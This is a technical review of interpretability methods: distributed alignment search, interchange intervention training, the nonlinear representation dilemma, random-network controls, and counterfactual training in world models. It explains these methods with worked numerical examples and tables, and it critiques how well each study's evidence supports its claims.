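Their example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. The options have the labels X, C, P and A, and the correct one, brown, comes second. The list of answers is just the four labels in order. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.85 gives the model's "reading" of the question:

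(0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06)

If the source is another question where the model favours the fourth option, swapping in the position subspace from that question should make the model favour A, the fourth option on the coconut question. Training adjusts the subspace until swaps between randomly paired prompts have this effect. The training target is always based on the option the model favours, even when that option is wrong.

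With the same data and training budget, the method performed on par with DAS. Muratore and Mathis also varied the supervision for one variable in Gemma-2 2B, the position of the correct option. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by between 0.07 and 1.34 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a narrower pool lowered it by 5.63. Random pairs from all 383 eligible prompts scored 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for full supervision. For locating this variable, a varied set of sources mattered more than matched pairs. This result is about the measuring method and does not show that a network can learn separate factors without counterfactual pairs.

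The method was weaker on *RAVEL*, where it did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested. Muratore and Mathis say this is because the model spreads its probability thinly over the possible answers. This weakness is important here because *RAVEL* is the task that checks whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged.

One of their tests shows that a network can use a subspace without relying on it alone. They found a subspace for the position of the correct option, then changed the option labels to digits. The model answered 95% of the questions with digit labels correctly. But when they replaced the subspace's values on these questions with values from questions with the original labels, the model switched to the source question's position in only 45–49% of cases. The model must also get the position from elsewhere on the questions with digit labels.

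### Can a flexible alignment fit any algorithm?

The nonlinear versions of DAS raise a problem that linear ones largely avoid. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map into new coordinates can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The assumptions are:

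- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitable neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Since every input has its own activations, the map can act as a lookup table. It can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables, and put each one in its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is then perfect, but the map, rather than the network, has carried out the algorithm.

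The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models of every size tested. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

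The obvious response is to require the map to be linear. In the same model, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly tracked its performance on the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify treating this as support for linear representations. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. The researchers advise using a linear map where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise making some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

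*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small recurrent networks do. This is limited support for linear maps, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

Restricting the test to linear maps is better justified when the claim is that each causal factor has its own direction or subspace, because that claim is itself about linear structure. A nonlinear map could pass the swap test even on the network that stores colour along u or w depending on the direction of travel, where colour has no constant direction. Its success would therefore not support the claim, even if the map had memorised nothing.

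Another safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike its training data. Sutter and colleagues found that the nonlinear map failed when they used different names for training and testing. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls on the nonlinear entries in their competition, to check that the variables are in the model rather than learned by the map.

### Structure in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit analyses and even DAS-like methods can all produce plausible findings from neural networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The scan appeared to show brain activity responding to the people's emotions because the researchers had tested many small regions of the brain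 without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper's demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews and BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as a statistical error, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and words such as "terrible" predict whether a review is positive. The probe therefore found real information that did not come from training the network.

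The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and report how much better the trained network does. For probes, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers or use a partly trained network. The paper calls such comparisons a low bar. They can show that training contributed something, but showing that counterfactual examples did would require a comparison with a network trained on factual data.

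A different control keeps the trained network but swaps a random subspace instead of the learned one. Muratore and Mathis ran this control on the tasks in *MIB*. For the position of the correct option, random subspaces of the same size gave 33% accuracy, compared with 84–100% for DAS at its best layers. For the carry in two-digit addition, they gave 26%, compared with 35% for DAS in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. The 35% is therefore only weak evidence that Gemma-2 has a subspace for the carry. The same control can be used for any low-dimensional edit, including the rank-4 edit that Liu and Chen make to their world model.

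Even if an explanation passes these controls, other explanations could pass them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. If a network used both copies of colour in h = s·u + t·v + s·w, and either was enough, removing one would have no effect, which might wrongly suggest that the network did not use it. Swaps can also succeed at several places in a network, and each could be mistaken for the location of the variable.

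### Edits that wake dormant pathways

All these tests assume that an edited network still works as usual. Grant and colleagues show that edits often produce activations outside the range that real inputs produce. For example, suppose the activations that real inputs produce for some category fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Swapping the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues found this problem in practice with three common methods: adding the average difference between two categories, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS.

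Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. In the example with two copies of colour, swapping only the unused copy gives a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same. Divergence is dangerous when the edit activates part of the network that real inputs leave inactive.

Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed into three units:

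unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units sum to more than zero, and otherwise B. There are two inputs of each kind. Inputs of type A give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of type B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the types is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so a researcher might add this vector to a B to turn it into an A:

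| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits seem to work, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every real input. The output confirms the researcher's hypothesis, but this edit doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal and a third answer, C. At some settings of the signal, the edited input gives C although no real input would. A researcher who tested the edit only at other settings would miss this.

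Their partial remedy is the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states that already have the values the edited state ĥ is supposed to have, and averages them to get a target h*. A red object moving left, for example, would provide a target for changing a blue object moving left to red. The loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h*)

and the training of DAS adds a multiple of it to the usual error. This changes which subspace the method selects, but leaves the network alone.

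In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested a version restricted to the subspaces for the causal variables, on artificial data with ten classes. It reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and raised accuracy from 99.7% to 99.9%. It also did better when the subspaces were learned on one group of classes and tested on another. Across these runs, the amount of divergence in training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group. Grant and colleagues note that a dormant pathway can still be active when divergence is lower, and that the second version has worked only in simple settings.

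The loss also requires natural examples of every combination used as a target. If every red object in the data moves right, there are no natural states to average for a red object moving left. The same is true of a city in both Japan and Europe. Yet edits that produce unseen combinations are the most informative ones for telling separate factors from correlated ones. Researchers who make these edits have to accept some divergence and check for its effects, for instance by looking for units that become active only after the edit.

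### Steering along curves

Straight-line edits can leave the natural range even when every value of a factor is common in the data. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, far from any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and replaced the model's activations with points along either the curve or a straight line. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they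 call "teleportation". At some points on the line, unrelated words had a higher combined probability than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this with months, letters and ages. They measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distance from the model's ordinary outputs along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. Across the four tasks, the straight-line total was on average 2.8 times the total for the curve. They also started from the outputs, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in a natural way. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line, although the match was looser for ages than for the other tasks.

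Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve only to activations from unedited runs. So although the curve is a nonlinear map and might seem to fit too easily, it could not have learned which edits would give the right outputs, unlike the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained.

The weekday test does not show that editing one factor leaves the others unchanged, because it replaces all of the model's activations at that layer. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. The prompt was a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary word for each position, and the model had to predict the next word. Its activations formed a curved sheet with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the row and kept the column, while moving along the other changed the column and kept the row. Row and column were therefore separate in the sheet's coordinates, but because the sheet was curved,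 neither had a constant direction in the full space. A search for a single direction per factor would have underestimated how separable they were.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a world model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The network predicts the next image from the previous one and an action. They edited its encoding of the car's position between two points and decoded the results as images. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the edits followed the fitted curve, but when they followed the straight line, it became blurred or ambiguously placed and then jumped to its destination. They also report that distances between activations match distances between "behaviours", but they computed the behaviours from the distances between activations, which partly guarantees the match. The decoded images are better evidence because they come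 from the network's own decoder.

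## Training that assigns each factor to a chosen part of the network

Swaps can be used to train a network as well as to test a finished one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called interchange intervention training, which fixes in advance where a variable should be represented and changes the network's weights until it is represented there. Distributed alignment search, published a year later, leaves the weights unchanged and searches for where the variable is represented.

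### Interchange intervention training

The method works as follows:

1. Write a causal model of the task, including its intermediate variables.
2. Assign each variable V to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. Draw a base input b and a source input s. Run the causal model on b, but give V the value it has on s. The output is the training target.
4. Make the matching interchange intervention on the assigned part of the network.
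5. Compare the network's output with the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The loss adds up these differences over pairs of inputs:

L = Σ ℓ(C(b, s), N(b, s))

Here C(b, s) is the causal model's output after the swap, N(b, s) is the network's, and ℓ measures the error. Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on inputs without a swap. The network itself produces the swapped-in state, so the layers below the swap learn from both runs.

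The network that adds three numbers shows why correct answers are not enough. Let the causal model compute S = x + y and then S + z, and assign S to a hidden unit p. Suppose ordinary training has produced

p = x + 0.5y
q = 0.5y + z
output = p + q

This network adds perfectly, but it splits y between two units. Take (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The source gives p = 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and the base gives q = 1.5 + 5 = 6.5. Swapping the source's p into the base run therefore gives 13, but the target is (4 + 5) + 5 = 14.

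Now let a be the weight of y in p and 1 − a its weight in q, so that the network still adds correctly. The squared error for this swap is 4(1 − a)². At a = 0.5 its slope is −4, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 raises a to 0.7. The swap then gives 13.4. Further steps move a towards 1, where p = x + y.

Geiger and colleagues give a similar example with a network that computes logical AND. The network gave the correct output for all four possible inputs but matched the causal model on only 26 of 32 swaps. After a single update, it matched on the other six as well.

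If the loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that each swap has the same effect on both. The loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero, and the two outputs then agree for every pair. In practice, training uses a sample of pairs and does not reduce the loss to zero. The guarantee also covers only swaps of one variable at a time.

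Training to zero loss reserves a part of the network for a factor, but it doesn't guarantee that the factor has a constant direction within that part. If the researcher assigns two units to the sum S, one could hold x and the other y. Swapping both units always swaps the sum, so the loss would be zero even though the network adds x and y only in a later layer. A single unit could also hold (x + y)³ if later layers undo the cube.

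### Results on digits, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues first used a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. Some digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The causal model has one variable for each digit, and they assigned each variable to a quarter of an early layer in an image-recognition network. The table gives results on test images with the combinations of digit and position that were missing from training.

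| Training | Correct answers | Swaps that match the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus labels for the digit in each part | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Standard, plus edited images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

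The full method also swaps states between positions. For example, it can put the state for a 2 at the bottom left into the top-right part. This creates, inside the network, a combination that the images lack, together with the correct answer. Without these swaps (last row), the network failed almost completely, although it still matched the causal model on 99% of swaps between training images. The network therefore had to learn to use the same code in every part, as well as keep the four digits in separate parts.

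In the second task, a network read a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and produced a series of moves on a grid. The researchers assigned size, colour and shape to three slices of 25 numbers each. Training included yellow circles and red squares but no commands about yellow squares. On those commands, the network produced the correct action sequence 56% of the time with standard training and 74% with swaps. Training the same slices to predict the labels, without any swaps, gave 77%. Swaps had a clearer advantage for small cylinders, another missing combination, with 66% against 39% for labels and 42% for standard training. Accuracy was low when the target lay in a direction that training had left out, at 0.3% with swaps and 15% with swaps and labels together.

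The third task was to classify the logical relation between two sentences. Geiger and colleagues assigned the relation between the sentences' verb phrases to a location in the language model BERT. When that location was in the sixth layer or later, BERT almost always answered correctly, both with and without swaps, but it did worse when the location was in an earlier layer. The choice of location also affected results on the other two tasks, so researchers can't assign a variable to just any location.

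### Parts that nobody assigned

Interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of the network that the researcher has left unassigned, and these may still do some of the work. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with the function 3x + 2. Suppose a researcher assigns x to unit p, and the network computes

p = x
q = 2p
output = p + q + 2

Swapping p also changes q, because the network computes q from p. Every swap of p therefore gives the right output, and the loss is zero. But p directly contributes a third of the output's slope, and the other two thirds comes through q, which has no counterpart in the causal model. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 4, swapping q alone changes the output from 5 to 1 + 8 + 2 = 11.

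The strict version of the training adds swaps of unassigned parts and requires them to have no effect. For an unassigned part U, the extra loss is

Σ ℓ(y_b, N_U(b, s))

where y_b is the correct output for the base and N_U(b, s) is the network's output after the swap of U. In the example, the network can satisfy this only by sending the whole computation through p. In the adding network, z would need a part of its own too, since swapping q changes the answer. Strict training therefore requires a causal model that covers everything the output depends on.

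Gupta and colleagues used it to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers whose internal algorithms are known. For 85 of them, the causal model was itself a transformer that the compiler Tracr had produced from a short program. The researchers assigned its attention heads and other components to some components of a new network and left the rest of the new network unassigned. They then compared the two kinds of training on 16 programs.

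Swapping unassigned components often changed the output after ordinary interchange intervention training, but almost never did after the strict version. In 14 of the 16 networks, swapping any one unassigned component changed at most 1% of outputs. In the other two, the largest effects were 4% and 9%.

Setting components to zero gave less clear results. In one network, zeroing the median unassigned component changed 75% of outputs. The strict loss allows this because it only requires an unassigned component to stay constant across the task's inputs. For example, if a component always supplies the 2 in 3x + 2, swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

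InterpBench deliberately trains networks to have a chosen structure. Because researchers know which components matter in these networks, they can check whether other methods find them. A method that tests connections by intervening on them clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), a difference that earlier comparisons had not settled. InterpBench assigns variables to whole components, so it doesn't yet test methods that look for directions or subspaces.

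### Swapping subskills between drivers

Interchange intervention training needs a causal model that gives the right output for every swap, and no such model exists for human skill. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents SAIL, a method from Toyota Research Institute that requires much less than such a model.

SAIL gives each person an embedding, a vector fitted to all of that person's recorded behaviour. It divides the embedding into slices, one for each subskill, such as a racing driver's gaze control or vehicle handling. One network uses the embedding to predict a trajectory by blending expert and novice trajectories. A second network predicts skill metrics from that trajectory. Each metric, such as the peak sideways force in a handling drill, is tied to one subskill.

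In some training steps, SAIL replaces one slice of a person's embedding with the same slice from another person's. Suppose Anna reaches 0.8 g in the handling drill and Ben reaches 1.1 g. When Ben's handling slice replaces Anna's, the second network should predict 1.1 g from the predicted trajectory. Nobody can record how Anna would drive with Ben's handling, so training uses Ben's metric as the target instead of a recorded trajectory.

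This is a weak target because the swap step scores only the metric for the swapped subskill. It doesn't penalise a swap of handling that also changes Anna's gaze, so in *RAVEL*'s terms it trains for Cause but not for Iso.

The racing data covers 1,545 simulator laps by 95 drivers, from novices to experts. Schrum and colleagues distinguished six subskills. They measured separation in three ways, with higher scores being better: whether each slice predicts its own metrics better than the others (alignment), whether a swap changes mainly the intended features of the trajectory (selectivity), and whether disturbing a slice affects its expected feature more than disturbing other slices does (influence).

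| Method, on racing data | Alignment | Selectivity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| SAIL without swaps | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| SAIL without swaps or blending | 1.11 | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Autoencoder with constraints from the metrics | 2.40 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| Contrastive learning | 1.73 | 0.45 | 1.85 |
| Autoencoder that favours independent factors | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.86 |
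| Plain autoencoder | 1.05 | 0.78 | 1.61 |

Schrum and colleagues conclude that removing the swaps substantially reduces all three scores, but their results support this only for alignment. Selectivity, which comes closest to measuring whether one factor can change alone, fell by 0.04, and influence fell by 0.35. Both drops are smaller than SAIL's standard errors for those scores, which are 0.06 and 0.46 respectively.

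Even the fall in alignment is hard to attribute to removing the swaps, because the paper describes the version without them as trained only to predict behaviour. If that version also lost the supervision from the metrics, nothing in its training would have made its slices match particular subskills. The autoencoder with constraints from the metrics reached 2.40 without swaps.

The baseball dataset is much smaller, with 74 swings from 13 players, plus synthetic players that the researchers made by altering the recordings. Alignment was again better with swaps (0.76 against 0.42), but the autoencoder with metric constraints scored 0.72. The differences in selectivity and influence were again too small to distinguish from noise.

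Swaps did not change the accuracy of predicted racing trajectories; the error was 2.75 with or without them. SAIL's estimates of overall skill agreed well with a professional coach's ratings of 22 new drivers (rank correlation 0.81). This agreement supports the embedding as a measure of skill, but does not test whether its slices are separate.

### Learning the causal links, or fixing them

Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, leave more to training. They add a context module to an image generator, just before the decoder that produces the image. The module computes each concept as a weighted sum of noise terms. For altitude and temperature, leaving out the constant, it might learn

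altitude = ε₁
temperature = −6.5ε₁ + ε₂

The training images come in one ordinary set and one set for each concept that someone has intervened on. For images in which someone has heated the air, the module sets the weight of −6.5 to zero and learns a new noise term for temperature. The researchers specify which concept was changed in each set but supply no matched pairs or causal graph.

To generate a combination that training never included, the module applies two such changes at once. Markham and colleagues compared the resulting images with real examples of the combination, using a distance for which lower is better:

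| Model | Simulated shapes, independent concepts | Simulated shapes, causally linked concepts | Rendered 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context module | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| Context module on a frozen generator | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| Context module, all sets pooled | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary generator, all sets pooled | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |

The pooled module is a well-designed control because it has the same architecture and images as the full one and lacks only the information about which concept changed. That information made a large difference on the simulated shapes. But the pooled module also can't be told which combination to generate, so part of the gap may come from that limitation rather than from a more entangled representation. On the 3D objects, the ordinary generator came close to the full module and beat the frozen version.

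In the frozen version, training changed only the added module, so the separation it produced is in that module. The original generator's representation did not change, and the factors can still be mixed there, as with the maps on frozen language models.

A causal autoencoder imposes more structure by using a causal graph to link its latent variables, the numbers into which it compresses an image. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) fixes the graph in advance, reserves a block of latent variables for each concept, and uses labels to train each block to predict its concept. To compute a counterfactual loss term, the model changes one block, calculates the effects on its descendants in the graph, decodes the result into an image and encodes that image again. In the new encoding, the changed block and its descendants should match their calculated values, and all other blocks should keep their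 original values.

On rendered scenes with coloured filters and shadows, the blocks' correlation score with the true factors was 98.9. Removing the counterfactual term lowered the score only to 97.4, while replacing the flexible noise distribution with a Gaussian one lowered it to 91.9. The counterfactual term adds little because the labels already tie each block to its concept.

That term also can't detect a wrong graph, because it measures whether the encoder and decoder agree with the graph, without using any real counterfactual images. If Jin and colleagues' method had a graph in which temperature causes altitude, the term would reward the network for moving the balloon whenever someone heated the air.

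*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) learns the graph instead, and uses simulator states to anchor the latent variables. Adding its module to one world model of three bodies under gravity raised the rate of picking the correct counterfactual outcome from 11% to 41%. An ablation on another world model makes the cause less clear. The baseline scored 11.5%, the full method 31.0%, and the method without its causal module 27.7%, so most of that gain came from other changes to the training.

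### Installed or emergent structure

All these methods begin with the researcher's list of factors, and most also fix which part of the network represents each one. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in interchange intervention training, the causal model is "supplied by the researcher and then tested or imposed". Success therefore shows that a network can represent the causal structure, but not that counterfactual information would have led the network to that structure without the researcher specifying it.

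The adding network illustrates the objection, because training can make p represent either x + y or y + z, and the network adds correctly in both cases. When p's value from (4, 5, 6) is swapped into (1, 3, 5), the target output is (4 + 5) + 5 = 14 if the researcher assigns p to x + y, and 1 + (5 + 6) = 12 if the researcher assigns it to y + z. Finding x + y in a network trained to represent it therefore only recovers the researcher's choice, and doesn't show which sum a network would compute without that training.

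One reply, which has some force, is that the researcher chooses the structure but not how well it works on new combinations. A network could reach a low loss on its training pairs and still fail on small cylinders, and the gain from 42% to 66% shows that the installed structure helped with commands outside the training data. Training can also fail to install the structure, as it did in BERT's early layers, so success is some evidence of what an architecture can support.

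But a combination that never appears as an input may still occur inside the network during training. Swapping the size slice from "small square" into "big cylinder" produces the internal state for a small cylinder, and the causal model can supply the answer. In the digit puzzle, the result depended entirely on such swaps. Performance on new combinations is stronger evidence if training also excluded them from the internal swaps. Even then, it is evidence that separate factors are useful, not that they emerge on their own.

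Geiger and colleagues' experiments with edited images bear more directly on whether separation emerges without training that specifies a location in the network. They moved a digit from one image into another and used the causal model to label the result. In the digit puzzle, training on these images raised the share of test swaps that matched the causal model from 20.6% to 92.0%, almost as high as training on the swaps themselves. However, the network's convolutional layers already keep different regions of an image apart, and standard training gave 88.8% on swaps between training images. Training on the edited images therefore seems to have extended a separation that the architecture had largely provided.

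BERT's architecture provides no such separation for the relation between two verb phrases. Training on edited sentences produced perfect answers, but swaps at the chosen location very rarely succeeded. The relation might have been represented elsewhere in the network, since the researchers tested only the locations they had picked. To show that the edited sentences created separate factors, one would have to run the same search on a network trained with them and a network trained without them.

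## Comparing models trained with and without counterfactuals

To find out whether counterfactual training separates factors, researchers can train two networks that differ only in that training and compare their representations. For a difference between them to be convincing evidence, the comparison has to meet six requirements:

1. The control is an otherwise identical network trained on factual data, with the same architecture, the same number of updates and as many examples.
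2. Both networks learn from the same labels. If only one of them learns where a hidden object is, the label may explain why it represents the object better.
3. There is also an untrained network, to show how much of the structure comes from the inputs and the architecture.
4. There are several networks with different random seeds for each kind of training, because the seed alone can affect disentanglement.
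5. The measure of separation is not something the loss rewards directly.
6. The test includes combinations of factors, or of changes to them, that never occurred in training. Otherwise a network could pass by learning each combination on its own.

Even then, the extra data alone might explain the result, without any comparison between the members of a pair. A further control can settle this by training a network on both members of every pair as ordinary examples, with no loss that compares them.

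### Two discs and three training sets

Liu and Chen come closest to this standard for the representation itself. In their simulation of two colliding discs, the network observes noisy positions and velocities for five steps and once more a little later, then predicts the next 12 steps without further observations. Each counterfactual trajectory departs from its factual counterpart at that last observation, when either one velocity component of one disc is changed (a single edit) or both are (a joint edit).

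They trained three groups of three networks. Every update used 192 trajectories, and only the mixture differed between groups:

| Group | Trajectories per update | Composition error | Terminal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual only | 192 factual | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With single edits | 96 factual, 96 single | 0.624 | 0.130 |
| With joint edits | 96 factual, 48 single, 48 joint | 0.495 | 0.050 |

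Both errors are for joint edits, and each figure is the median of three networks. The terminal error is the error in the predicted state after 12 steps. The composition error measures how far the hidden state departs from additive composition. Let Δx and Δy be the changes in the hidden state when only the horizontal or only the vertical velocity changes, and let Δxy be the change when both do. Then

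E = 2‖Δxy − (Δx + Δy)‖ / (‖Δxy‖ + ‖Δx + Δy‖)

This error is zero if the separate effects add up exactly. If Δxy and Δx + Δy had the same length, the angle between them would be about 51, 36 and 29 degrees for the three errors in the table. So even in the best group, the combined effect differed noticeably from the sum of the separate effects.

The comparison meets several of the requirements. The groups had the same architecture and 1,680 updates each, and all learned to predict the same physical quantities. The loss did not reward additivity. The single-edit networks had never seen a joint edit, so their lower composition error extends to a new combination of changes. The joint-edit group cannot provide this evidence because it was tested on the kind of edit it had trained on.

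A weakness of this comparison is that each group had only three networks. If training made no difference, all three networks in one group would still do better than all three in another by chance 1 time in 20. The actual result was less clear-cut than that, because some networks trained with joint edits had higher composition errors than some trained only with single edits. Each network was scored on 101 test cases, but adding more would make that network's score more precise without making up for the small number of networks. Liu and Chen therefore describe the trend as an association between groups and do not claim a general effect of training.

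### Other reasons for a lower composition error

An untrained network might also do well on this measure. If an edit is small enough, any smooth network responds to it almost additively:

h(v + δ) ≈ h(v) + J·δ

Here v is the velocity, δ is the edit, and J is the matrix of slopes of the hidden state at v. The edits were as large as 0.264, when the edited disc's speed was at most about 0.67. Even over that range, a network with random weights might respond fairly linearly, but Liu and Chen did not test one. Additivity at one velocity also does not imply that each component has the same direction at every velocity, because J may vary with velocity.

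The edits in the test were also new to the factual-only networks. An edit makes a disc's velocity jump without a collision, whereas in factual data the last observation agrees with the earlier ones, apart from noise. The other two groups had seen such jumps in training and may have responded more regularly for that reason, whether or not they had learned to separate the two velocity components. Training a network on edited trajectories without their factual twins would show whether the pairing matters.

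If all the groups drew on the same 4,096 training cases, the factual-only networks also saw fewer different trajectories and saw each one more often.

The way Liu and Chen measured the error further complicates the comparison. They first whitened the hidden states using the spread of each network's own factual states. This magnifies directions in which factual states barely vary, and an edit may move the state along those directions more in one group than in another.

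The difference was smaller on a second measure. Liu and Chen ran each network for 12 steps twice, once from its actual state after a joint edit and once from a state made by adding the changes from the two single edits. The distance between the two resulting hidden states was 0.293 for networks trained only on factual data, 0.229 for those trained with single edits, and 0.218 for those trained with joint edits as well, so adding joint edits made little difference.

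### A four-dimensional edit

Liu and Chen also tried to produce counterfactual trajectories by editing the hidden state directly:

1. For each of 1,024 single edits, subtract the hidden state for the factual observation from the hidden state for the edited one.
2. Find the r directions that capture as much of these differences as possible, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts how far to move along these directions, given the requested edit and the discs' current positions and velocities.
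4. For a new case, add the predicted change to the factual hidden state once, then let the network predict 12 steps on its own.

The method failed with r = 1 and r = 2. The smallest value that worked was r = 4, which is also the number of velocity components (two for each disc), but r = 3 was not tested.

The fitted change has the form

δz = U(Pe + Qs + b)

where e lists the requested changes to the four velocity components, s lists the current positions and velocities, and P, Q and b come from the fit. The term UPe moves the hidden state in a fixed direction for each velocity component, whatever the discs are doing. The remaining terms do not depend on the edit. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the velocity components have approximately constant directions over the tested range, which the composition error alone could not show.

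Liu and Chen do not interpret the individual columns of U, because rotating them leaves the subspace unchanged. The columns of UP stay the same under such a rotation, so that objection does not apply to them. However, the experiment cannot show that counterfactual training produced these directions, because Liu and Chen did not try the edit on the factual-only networks.

To test whether the method replicates, Liu and Chen fixed the procedure and then applied it to three new networks trained with single edits. A network passed if at least 80% of edits met every criterion, both in trajectories without contact and in trajectories with a collision. The criteria included changing the right velocity, leaving the other positions and velocities roughly unchanged, and predicting the later trajectory. Two networks passed. The third reached 97.3% with collisions but only 71.1% without contact. Two of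 the three networks again passed when the directions and map fitted at one time step were used unchanged at neighbouring steps.

These pass rates are weaker evidence than they look. The permitted error in the edited velocity was at least 0.139, which is larger than two of the three edit sizes (0.066 and 0.132), so a network that ignored one of these smaller edits could still meet that criterion. The controls provide better evidence. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks, and the checks for doing nothing, editing the wrong disc and editing at the wrong time all gave the expected results.

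The directions and map fitted to single edits also worked for joint edits. The share of joint edits that met the criteria was 90.1% in the single-edit group and 98.0% in the joint-edit group. The joint-edit group did better even though the added change matched the network's own response less closely. The relative distance between the two within the four dimensions was 0.770, compared with 0.631 in the single-edit group.

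### The position test and the spread of the edit

The same approach failed for position. Liu and Chen moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 in an arena where its centre could range over 9.5 units. The intended edit gave acceptable trajectories in all three networks they tested, but so did a random change and no change. This is probably because such small shifts left the factual trajectory close enough to the counterfactual one to be acceptable. The control that edited the wrong disc also failed to show that the effect was specific. The networks may still have had separate directions for position, but this test could not detect them.

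Even a successful velocity edit spread beyond the four-dimensional subspace where it was made. Liu and Chen approximated each network's next step by a linear map and measured how much of the network's response to a change in the subspace stayed there. Typically only 1.6–2.8% did, and the rest went into the other 188 dimensions. They conclude that an edit can enter the network through this small subspace, but that the subspace does not store velocity independently of the other dimensions.

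The architecture makes much of this spread unavoidable. A new observation of a disc can immediately change only 16 of the 192 numbers in the hidden state, and the network overwrites those 16 at every step, so an edit can last only if its effect passes into the rest of the state.

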